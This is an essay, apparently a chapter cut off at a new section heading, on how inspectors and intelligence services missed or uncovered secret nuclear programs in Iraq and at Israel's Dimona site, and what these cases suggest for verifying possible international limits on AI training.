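# Detecting clandestine weapons programs: lessons for AI verification

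## Hidden programs and the ways of finding them

A clandestine program is weapons work that a state hides from those entitled to know about it. Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret nuclear programs after joining the treaty that forbade them, and the Soviet Union did the same with biological weapons. Israel had not signed such a treaty, but it misled the American visitors it had agreed to admit to its reactor. Outsiders eventually found most of the programs on record, often years late and sometimes by luck.

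These cases now interest people who propose international limits on artificial intelligence, because they want to know whether a government could secretly break such limits. Nuclear history is the longest record of how states cheat and who detects it. The term "clandestine program" therefore also covers AI work that a state conducts secretly in violation of an agreement.

### Bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in long rows of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons use uranium enriched to around 90 percent. Reactors turn some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium. Reprocessing dissolves the used fuel and chemically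 separates the plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing also serve civilian nuclear power, so the existence of a plant is weak evidence of its purpose.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why inspectors track nuclear material rather than the weapons themselves. Getting the material is the hardest step in building a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

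Enrichment and reprocessing plants can be hard to find. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cites an estimate by the nuclear specialist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, about enough for one bomb, would cover some 500 square meters and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Centrifuges run under vacuum, so a leak mostly pulls air in and lets little uranium out. According to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that Cochran also cites, a state could have a crude reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium running four to six months after breaking ground.

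### How safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors visit its plants, take measurements, compare what they find with the plants' records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

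The model for these agreements, an IAEA document called INFCIRC/153, sets the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. In 1977, an IAEA advisory group set numerical guidelines, not requirements, for the quantities and detection times. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, allowing for losses in processing: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Detection time is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the quantities are about eight times too high. He also thinks the detection times are too long. The IAEA estimates that a state that has prepared everything else needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, but its goal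 is to detect the loss within one month. Even a warning within days would leave too little time for diplomacy.

The accounting centers on the material balance, which compares the nuclear material that should exist, given past operations, with the material the plant can show. The two never match exactly, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Cochran puts the unexplained difference at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 percent of the material processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year processes about 800 kilograms of plutonium, since the fuel is about 1 percent plutonium. Between 4 and 8 kilograms therefore go unexplained in an ordinary year, which is up to one significant quantity. Cochran argues that at a plant ten times larger, the state could remove enough for a bomb in about a month with little risk of detection, "absent an informer".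 His figures date from 2005, and better instruments can reduce the error but not eliminate it. Seals and cameras are used partly to close this gap.

The advisory group's other two numbers concern that error. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a real diversion, and false alarm probability is the chance that they announce one that never happened. If inspectors react to smaller discrepancies, they catch more thefts but also accuse more innocent operators. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* If each facility had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false alarm each year, the IAEA would wrongly suspect about thirteen operators a year of stealing bomb material.

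Observers can make the same two errors about whole programs. A false negative is a real program that they miss, and a false positive is a program they wrongly believe exists, such as the one the United States went to war over in Iraq in 2003. Observers tend to discover false positives eventually but may never discover false negatives, so any count of detection failures is a minimum.

### Correctness and completeness

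A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites and measuring what is there. To test completeness, they have to show that there are no undeclared sites anywhere in the country, which they cannot do by visiting only the declared ones.

The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The IAEA was therefore always formally responsible for checking that declarations were complete. In practice, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains, the system concentrated on declared material in declared facilities until the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991. Routine inspectors went to agreed points inside those facilities and had little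 reason to go elsewhere.

The agreement does contain a stronger tool. If the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may extend to places the state has never declared. The state has to consent. If it refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent and then report the refusal to the United Nations Security Council. Requesting a special inspection comes close to a public accusation, and the IAEA has rarely done it.

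The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, makes such access more routine. A state that accepts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take environmental samples (dust, soil, water or air that a laboratory analyzes for traces of nuclear work). Baker says the political bar to investigating a suspect site is much lower with a protocol in place.

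Even so, assurance about completeness comes slowly. For 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force, 137 of which also had protocols. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of those 137 states, but could conclude this only for declared material in another 61. The narrower conclusion does not imply suspicion, since the evaluation takes years, but the IAEA gave its full assurance for only about 41 percent of the states with comprehensive agreements.

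Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system where a protocol is in force, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts at serious cheating to test the stronger system against. Protocols are also voluntary, and a government planning a secret enrichment plant has an obvious reason not to sign one.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The negotiators had judged inspection impracticable, and they had some reason to. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a few vials are enough to grow a new stock, so nobody can draw up a material balance for anthrax.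 Members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefense work and commercial secrets. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counts only two major arms control agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements, one on chemical weapons and the other on conventional forces in Europe.

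### Channels of evidence

A channel is a route by which evidence of a hidden program reaches the outside. The main ones are:

- routine inspection of declared sites
- visits that the host state arranges and escorts
- physical traces, which environmental sampling picks up
- images from above, along with the other remote sensors that a state uses to check on a rival (diplomats call these "national technical means")
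- insiders, whether defectors, spies or employees who talk
- purchases and shipments of equipment and materials
- records, such as operating logs and accounts, which inspectors can compare with one another and with the material itself.

Mayhew and colleagues write that no verification measure is a "golden key", and that the measures have to complement one another. Different organizations also control them. The IAEA runs inspections and analyzes samples, but it has no spies or satellites of its own. Baker notes that it relies on tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer to find undeclared sites. Those agencies choose what to share and when.

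States use denial and deception against every channel. Denial keeps observers from seeing something, for instance by putting a roof over it. Deception leads them to believe something false, for instance that the building is a textile mill. Mayhew and colleagues write that in most arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side agreed not to hinder the other's satellites by deliberate concealment. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention contain no such promise.

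Finding a program usually happens in stages. The first lead is the earliest sign of it, confirmation is the evidence that establishes what it is, and exposure is when the public learns of it. These often come through different channels. For example, a customs officer might notice an odd order for steel tubes, a sample wiped from a wall might establish years later what the tubes were for, and a dissident who knew about neither the order nor the sample might tell the public about the program. Governments may also keep a confirmed finding secret, since announcing it reveals to the other side which channel to close. A single "date of discovery" doesn't distinguish these stages. If the program's start date is known, the time from then to the first lead measures how long concealment worked. A long gap between the first lead and confirmation tends to mean that the evidence also fit an innocent explanation.

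### What an AI agreement would have to detect

Developers train the most capable AI systems on clusters of thousands of specialized chips, and most proposals for limiting AI start from those chips. One comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties would not trust each other.

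Inspectors under such an agreement would have to look for three things. A state might operate a chip cluster that it never declared. It might use a declared cluster for training that the agreement forbids. Or its scientists might do forbidden research, for example on more efficient training methods, with comparatively few chips.

An undeclared cluster is a problem of completeness, much like a hidden centrifuge hall, although a large cluster draws far more electricity. Undeclared use of a declared cluster is a problem of correctness, because inspectors know where the cluster is but must establish what it has been used for. Arms control offers a partial precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Watching the gate would not be enough for AI,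 because a trained model can leave over a cable. Forbidden research looks more like the biological case, where the evidence lies mainly in what people know and write down.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training could become no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. The preparation would include developing methods of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that states could strengthen later, as they did with nuclear safeguards. His argument covers industrial-scale training on specialized chips, but not research that needs few of them.

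Andersson Sundén and colleagues see more problems with the comparison. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector checks whether a substance is present. Nuclear material is also dual-use, which weakens the contrast, but inspectors can measure uranium enrichment with an instrument. The researchers add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, too fast for fixed inspection rules, and that the engineers an inspectorate would need can earn several times an inspector's salary in industry.

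No agreement of this kind exists. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories said the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have reported that the November round took place.

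President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met President Xi later that day, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

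## Routine inspection: how Iraq's program was missed before 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on its nuclear material. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, it also had a secret program to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that Iraq devoted equipment and personnel worth perhaps $5-10 billion to it between 1981 and 1991. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, gives only a minimum for enrichment alone, "more than $1 billion". The cost is uncertain, but on either figure, inspectors and several intelligence services missed a very large program.

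### What inspectors visited at Tuwaitha

Iraq had planned from the start to use safeguarded facilities as cover. Albright and Hamza (1998), in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe a plan that Hamza wrote in the early 1970s as an Iraqi nuclear official. Iraq would buy complete nuclear facilities abroad, accept inspections, then either cheat at those facilities or secretly build copies of them. In 1976 it bought the Osirak reactor from France. Iraqi scientists intended to irradiate undeclared uranium in it to make plutonium, remove the uranium before each inspection, and defeat the cameras. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it started up. Late that year the Iraqi leadership decided to secretly enrich uranium instead.

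Much of the early enrichment work took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research center near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. They went to two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the 1991 inspections, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these places occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi scientists began enriching uranium in Building 80, elsewhere on the site, in the spring of 1988. By the end of 1990 they had made about 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 percent. At two visits a year, inspectors would have come to Tuwaitha about five times in that period.

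IAEA inspectors had no routine right to enter Building 80, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but Davis and Kay point out that it had never used that power anywhere, and that no NPT member had requested a special inspection in Iraq or supplied evidence for one. The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Newspapers had for years speculated about secret work at Tuwaitha, but nobody had given the inspectors evidence firm enough to act on.

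Iraq also cheated inside the area that inspectors did visit. It secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium in the Soviet-built reactor, using uranium it had put into a fuel bundle supplied only for display. It separated another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Both amounts were tiny compared with the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity, but inspectors did not learn of them until 1991.

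A more dangerous breach was under way when the war began. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered its scientists to turn the highly enriched uranium fuel under IAEA safeguards into a bomb within six months. Inspectors could have discovered the loss at their next visit, but they came only about every six months, so diverting the fuel soon after a visit might have given Iraq most of the time it wanted. The work was several months behind schedule when the bombing stopped it in January 1991. The inspectors first learned of this "crash program" in 1995, after its former supervisor, Hussein Kamel, defected.

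### Why analysts overlooked the calutrons

Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation, in machines that Americans call calutrons. A strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 ions follow a slightly tighter curve than the uranium-238 ions, so separate collectors can catch the two isotopes. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It then abandoned them for a cheaper process and declassified much of the technology.

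Analysts assumed that nobody would go back to using calutrons to enrich uranium. American experts had discounted them as slow and inefficient, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), and most thought Iraq was pursuing centrifuges. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error, which the IAEA and independent experts shared. Even after inspectors began to find evidence of calutrons, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq was using them.

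Iraq had good reasons to choose this method. Its engineers could learn it from open literature, and the machines had few fast-moving parts. Iraq also had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. Export controls did not cover the main equipment, so Iraq could shop for it without attracting much attention. The State Electric Establishment ordered the iron cores of the magnets from a European foundry in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi plants machined them to their final dimensions. A finished magnet with its coil was about 5.5 meters across and weighed over 50 tons.

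The experts were largely right about the machines' performance. Iraq had planned 90 separators at Tarmiya, its first production plant, north of Baghdad, but had installed only eight by January 1991. In their best month, those eight made about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which Albright calculates was about 5 percent of their design output. He thinks Tarmiya could not have produced enough for a bomb before 1992, and probably not until at least a year or two after that. But the experts were wrong to infer that Iraq would therefore choose a better method, because Iraq cared more about what it could build and hide than about the cost per kilogram.

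This assumption affected how analysts interpreted what they saw. Tarmiya covered about 800,000 square meters and had a 175-megawatt substation, with more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers flanking its main process building. Iraq buried the power lines to disguise how much electricity the plant used. It also left out the air defenses and multiple fences that might have marked the site as important, although the army closed off the surrounding area. During the war, analysts identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. A centrifuge plant needs relatively little electricity, so the large power supply should have counted against that explanation. Using power demand to find hidden AI clusters presents a similar problem, since a big substation has many possible explanations.

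Western governments did have leads on the centrifuges. Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge components and know-how in Europe by mid-1988, according to *Early Western Assessments*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Governments concluded that Iraq intended to build a secret centrifuge plant but was still at an early stage. In early 1990 they believed that Iraq had no enrichment installation, although the calutrons in Building 80 had been running for almost two years.

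The list of bombing targets reflected this belief. On 16 January 1991, the eve of the air campaign, it contained two nuclear targets. According to FAS, inspectors later found more than twenty sites involved in the program, including sixteen they described as main facilities. Even some centrifuge work, at the Al Furat plant, escaped notice. *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesman after the war, aircraft had never attacked the plant because planners had taken it for general industry. This mistake probably did little harm, since a CIA report, *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf War*, describes Al Furat as an empty shell at the time.

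The short list also made the bombing look more successful than it was. The US General Accounting Office found that wartime damage assessments counted 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed. That count left out sites nobody had listed. In January the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, said the raids had "neutralized" Iraq's nuclear manufacturing capability.

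Tarmiya became a priority target by accident. Early in the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the plant's largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Planners concluded that the plant was important, and heavy raids destroyed it. The raids also destroyed a site at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, which planners recognized because its buildings were identical to Tarmiya's. Iraq had been building Ash Sharqat as a duplicate in case it lost Tarmiya. It had hired a Yugoslav company to build Tarmiya but used only Iraqis at Ash Sharqat, which reduced the number of foreigners who might talk.

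### The warning from CERN

The physicist André Gsponer says he recognized Iraq's interest in calutrons twelve years before the inspectors did. He was working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, in 1979 when a visiting Iraqi engineer asked detailed questions about a large magnet. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008), Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium electromagnetically. The engineer's superior was Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had done research at CERN and later ran Iraq's enrichment program. In 1980, Gsponer warned in a paper for an NPT conference that electromagnetic enrichment had become a proliferation risk, and he mentioned Iraq. Few people took any interest, and he eventually stopped raising the issue in public. He and Jean-Pierre Hurni set out the technical case in a 1995 report,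 after the inspectors had found the calutrons.

Part of this account holds up well, since Albright, relying on Hamza and on Iraqi documents, also dates Iraq's first work on related topics to the 1970s. But the visit was weak evidence when it happened. The CERN physicist who met the engineer saw no particular significance in it because the information was already public. Iraq did not formally decide to build an enrichment program until more than two years after the visit, and it eventually chose a different magnet design. An intelligence service that knew of the visit would have had a reason to watch for calutrons, but hardly proof of a program.

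Erkman and colleagues go further, suggesting that Western governments tolerated the program because it was politically useful. Davis and Kay concede that the American tilt toward Iraq during its war with Iran may have made concealment easier. But the stronger claim is hard to reconcile with how the Gulf War was fought. By January 1991 the United States had every reason to destroy Iraq's calutrons, yet its planners listed only two nuclear targets and discovered Tarmiya's importance through a stray attack. Gsponer's warning more likely never reached anyone who would have acted on it.

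### The discovery in 1991

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement had contained. Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and facilities, and allowed the IAEA to inspect suspected sites as well as declared ones. Governments supplied intelligence to guide the inspectors. On 18 April, Iraq declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons.

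The first team arrived on 14 May. It located most of the safeguarded fuel, but the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha were empty. Iraqis had removed the equipment, done further damage to some buildings after the bombing, and covered the traces with rubble from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, Thorne writes, the inspectors noticed the enormous electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, which explained neither the electrical supply nor the cabinets. The team photographed the buildings and left without knowing their purpose.

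The explanation came from an Iraqi who defected that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* reported on 4 June that he had driven up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum. He told the Americans that he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Veterans of the American wartime calutron program then studied the photographs from Tarmiya and could make sense of the power supply and layout. The defector had supplied the hypothesis that analysts had ruled out, which let them interpret evidence they already had.

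Overhead images then helped inspectors find the equipment. As soon as the first team had left, the images showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnet parts, near Tuwaitha and trucking them away. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter the military camp where the trucks had gone, but guards turned them away. By the time Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty.

Inspectors had given at least six hours' notice before each of these attempts, but on 28 June they gave none. When guards at a compound in Fallujah blocked the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower inside the fence and saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Colleagues drove about 30 kilometers around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired at them. Many of the loads were only partly covered, and the photographs were the first physical proof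 that Iraq had a major undeclared program and was hiding it. When the inspectors demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one for them.

The Security Council increased the pressure, and on 7 July Iraq declared electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment methods. It also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some of it a by-product of making phosphate fertilizer.

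Swipe samples, dust wiped from surfaces, gave the inspectors evidence that did not depend on Iraqi statements. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna had to apply or develop new methods to analyze them (Donohue and Zeisler 1992), and it found uranium whose isotopes did not match anything Iraq had declared. Some of it contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) credits the samples and further inspections with leading to Iraq's disclosure, while Thorne (1992) and Davis and Kay (1992) give most of the credit to the convoy and the diplomatic pressure. The samples' more distinctive contribution was to establish which process Iraq had used, even where it had removed the machines.

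Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. On 23 and 24 September, a team under Kay entered two buildings in central Baghdad at dawn. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a more recent defector had identified the building and the room where Iraq kept the records. One of the buildings stood across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. The team found calculations for an implosion bomb, a progress report on its components, and personnel and purchasing records. When the inspectors refused to give up the documents, Iraqi security held the team in the parking lot until 28 September. During the standoff, the inspectors read some of the papers to their headquarters by telephone. They eventually took about 70,000 pages to Vienna. The papers established that the enriched uranium was for a bomb, and in October Iraq admitted that it had done weapons research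 and that its Al Atheer site served the weapons program.

Iraq had hidden its calutrons for about nine and a half years, counting from the decision in late 1981, when the defector gave the first effective lead in May 1991. Confirmation and public exposure followed within about two months. The centrifuge program was easier to notice than to confirm. Iraq's team began work on centrifuges only after August 1987, and its foreign purchases attracted attention within about a year, but confirmation took until July 1991. Export controls had given governments a way to notice the centrifuge program, but they did not cover most calutron parts.

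### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for its goal of producing proposals within two years. The IAEA could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, including environmental sampling, which it began using in 1996. The changes that required new treaty authority became the Additional Protocol.

These reforms dealt most directly with the failure at Tuwaitha. With a protocol in force, inspectors already at the site could have asked to enter Building 80 at two hours' notice. Iraq could hardly have removed the separators in that time, and cleaning away every trace of enriched uranium would have been harder still. Iraq would also have had to report its uranium production from phosphates, giving inspectors another figure to check.

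Tarmiya would still have been harder to detect. It had no declared nuclear material and did not begin enriching uranium until 1990, so a swipe would have found nothing during most of its construction. A protocol would have let inspectors ask to go there, but they would have needed a reason to choose it over the other plants in Iraq. Satellite images of the transformers could have given them one, if the analyst still considered calutrons possible.

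## Visits arranged by the host: Dimona and the practice of deception

The inspectors at Tuwaitha had a legal right to be there and to measure the material Iraq had declared, but the American scientists who visited Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex in the Negev desert, were guests. Israel decided when they came, how long they stayed and what they saw. Eight or nine teams (published counts differ) visited between 1961 and 1969, and none learned that the site had an underground plant for extracting plutonium.

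Most of this history comes from American government papers that William Burr and Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, have published through the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

### How Washington missed the reactor

Shimon Peres, then the top official in Israel's defense ministry, signed a secret agreement with France in October 1957. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) reports that France was to provide a large plutonium-producing reactor like one of its own at Marcoule. Norway agreed in 1959 to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Israel build a small research reactor at Soreq, which gave Israel a public explanation for much of its nuclear activity.

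American spy planes may have provided the first lead. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, later said that U-2 aircraft had photographed the excavations by mid-1958 and that analysts had judged them a "probable" nuclear site. By his account, the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and neither man reacted. Cohen and Burr are still puzzled about whether the photographs went any further.

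Other clues are better documented. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Intelligence officers assumed he meant Soreq, and the State Department filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy. In mid-1959 a secret source reported on the Negev site, but analysts dismissed the report because it also contained claims they knew to be false (National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*). Norwegian diplomats told a U.S. AEC official about the heavy water in June 1959, but the memo of the conversation did not reach senior State Department officials or the CIA until December 1960.

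The lead that Washington finally followed came in late July 1960, when an employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor told the embassy that French workers were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba. Washington sent follow-up questions in October, with routine priority. A French atomic energy official flatly denied any collaboration on a power reactor. The denial was literally true, because Dimona was not designed to generate power. In November Henry Gomberg, a Michigan professor advising the Israelis on nuclear training, concluded from conversations with his hosts that they had a large secret project. Military attachés had also photographed the site. On 8 December, the US intelligence agencies concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". American newspapers reported the story within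 two weeks.

Israel kept the reactor secret for about three years after the agreement, although the first leads arrived within roughly six months. An American post-mortem in January 1961 found that the agencies could have recognized the project at least a year earlier from information the government already had. Cohen and Burr argue that the delay mattered a great deal because early American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

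### The terms of the visits

Eisenhower wanted the IAEA to inspect Dimona. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion refused to accept international safeguards "until all reactors are treated as equals", but said that representatives of friendly powers could visit. From January 1961 onward, the United States repeatedly asked for a date. Israel cited a domestic political crisis and the Jewish holidays, and eventually offered mid-May.

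Two AEC scientists spent Saturday 20 May at the site, escorted by Dimona's director and a senior Israeli scientist. Their hosts described the reactor as a stage in Israel's preparation for nuclear power. According to the National Security Archive, the visitors concluded that it was of the "peaceful character previously described to the United States". Ten days later President Kennedy met Ben-Gurion in New York, and they discussed the nuclear issue for ten to fifteen minutes of a friendly conversation. A second visit, in September 1962, was improvised and so inadequate that officials in Washington asked for a regular system of visits.

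Kennedy demanded visits every six months. A State Department memo in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* explains the interval. An operator would replace the reactor's fuel about every two years for research, but after about six months to make weapons plutonium, because plutonium left in a reactor for longer accumulates isotopes that make it less suitable for a bomb. Annual visits could therefore miss a complete cycle. In July 1963 Kennedy warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information on Dimona. Eshkol agreed to regular visits in August but did not commit to two a year, and six annual visits followed from 1964 to 1969 (National Security Archive (2019)).

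The fullest account of the negotiations is in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reproduces an essay from Cohen and Burr's document collection. In October 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after Israel's elections, more than a year away. American agencies calculated that Dimona could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium in the two years between visits, enough for up to two test devices. President Johnson insisted on an earlier date, and in December Eshkol offered 30 January 1965, which gave his staff about eight weeks to prepare.

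Washington then asked for at least two days on site, full access to the facilities and their operating records, and permission to make independent measurements. It also wanted the team to verify where any plutonium was and what Israel was using it for. Eshkol rejected these terms, saying the visitors had to be "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'" because an inspection would prejudice Israeli sovereignty. Israel gave the team one day, again a Saturday, and refused to admit it on the Friday, citing the difficulty of warning the staff who would be at work.

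### How Israel hid the reprocessing plant

The January 1964 team spent about eleven hours at Dimona and believed it had seen every significant facility. It found no means of separating plutonium from used fuel, so it concluded that Israel's present intention was research and that Israel would need two or three years to build a bomb after deciding to do so. The 1965 team found its visit rushed but still thought it a satisfactory basis for judging the site. It reported that "nothing suggests an early development of weapons program". Its members had heard that Dimona had little direction and no approved budget. Their report, in the National Security Archive's collection, describes a fuel fabrication plant on standby since 1 January and a metal plant about to close. Cohen and Burr think this picture of decline may have been part of the deception.

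French contractors were in fact finishing a large reprocessing plant deep beneath the site. Israel had bought it from the French company Saint-Gobain, outside the official agreement between the governments. Construction continued after President de Gaulle ended his government's involvement in 1960. The contractors completed the plant around 1965, and Israel reportedly began producing plutonium in 1966. It assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, according to an article on the National Security Archive's site.

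Putting the plant underground hid it from aircraft and from visitors walking through the buildings, and the restrictions on the visits kept the scientists from finding it indirectly. With operating records and independent measurements, they could have estimated how much plutonium the reactor had made and asked to see it, but they had neither. The AEC knew of this limitation before the annual visits started. In 1963 one of its officials, Algie Wells, acknowledged that visitors without access to the internal records could not give assurance that Israel was not using the material for military purposes.

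Israeli statements about reprocessing also changed. In 1961 Israeli officials said they planned to build separation facilities, in 1962 they said they had no such plans, and in 1964 they told the visitors that they had delayed building a pilot plant. These contradictions should have made analysts reluctant to trust the latest version.

Some American officials had been closer to the truth before anyone visited. In December 1960 John McCone, chairman of the AEC, told Eisenhower that his staff believed Dimona had a chemical separation plant. Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* describes an intelligence report from the same month that linked the reactor to plutonium production for weapons. But a national estimate of January 1963 found no evidence to "confirm or deny" that separation facilities existed, and by late 1964 the agencies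 were assuming that there were none. They seem to have given too much weight to a guided tour that found nothing.

Washington also relied on that assumption to estimate how much warning it would get. Analysts reasoned that a bomb program would begin with a political decision to build a separation plant, that the plant would take about two years to build, and that annual visits would reveal the construction. But Israel had already made that decision when it planned the site in the 1950s.

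Other channels produced contrary evidence. Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina and refused to discuss its uranium supplies. It was also working with a French company on a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In 1963 Robert Webber, the science attaché at the US embassy, assumed that Israel was not seriously trying to build nuclear weapons, but by 1965 he was convinced that it was, and he suspected deception. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, several Israeli sources told the embassy in February 1967 that Israel had completed a reprocessing plant at Dimona or was about to. The public learned about the plant in October 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described it to the Sunday Times of London. Francis Perrin, the former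 head of the French atomic energy commission, then confirmed that France had helped build it. It is still unclear when the US government became certain.

### How far Washington wanted to know

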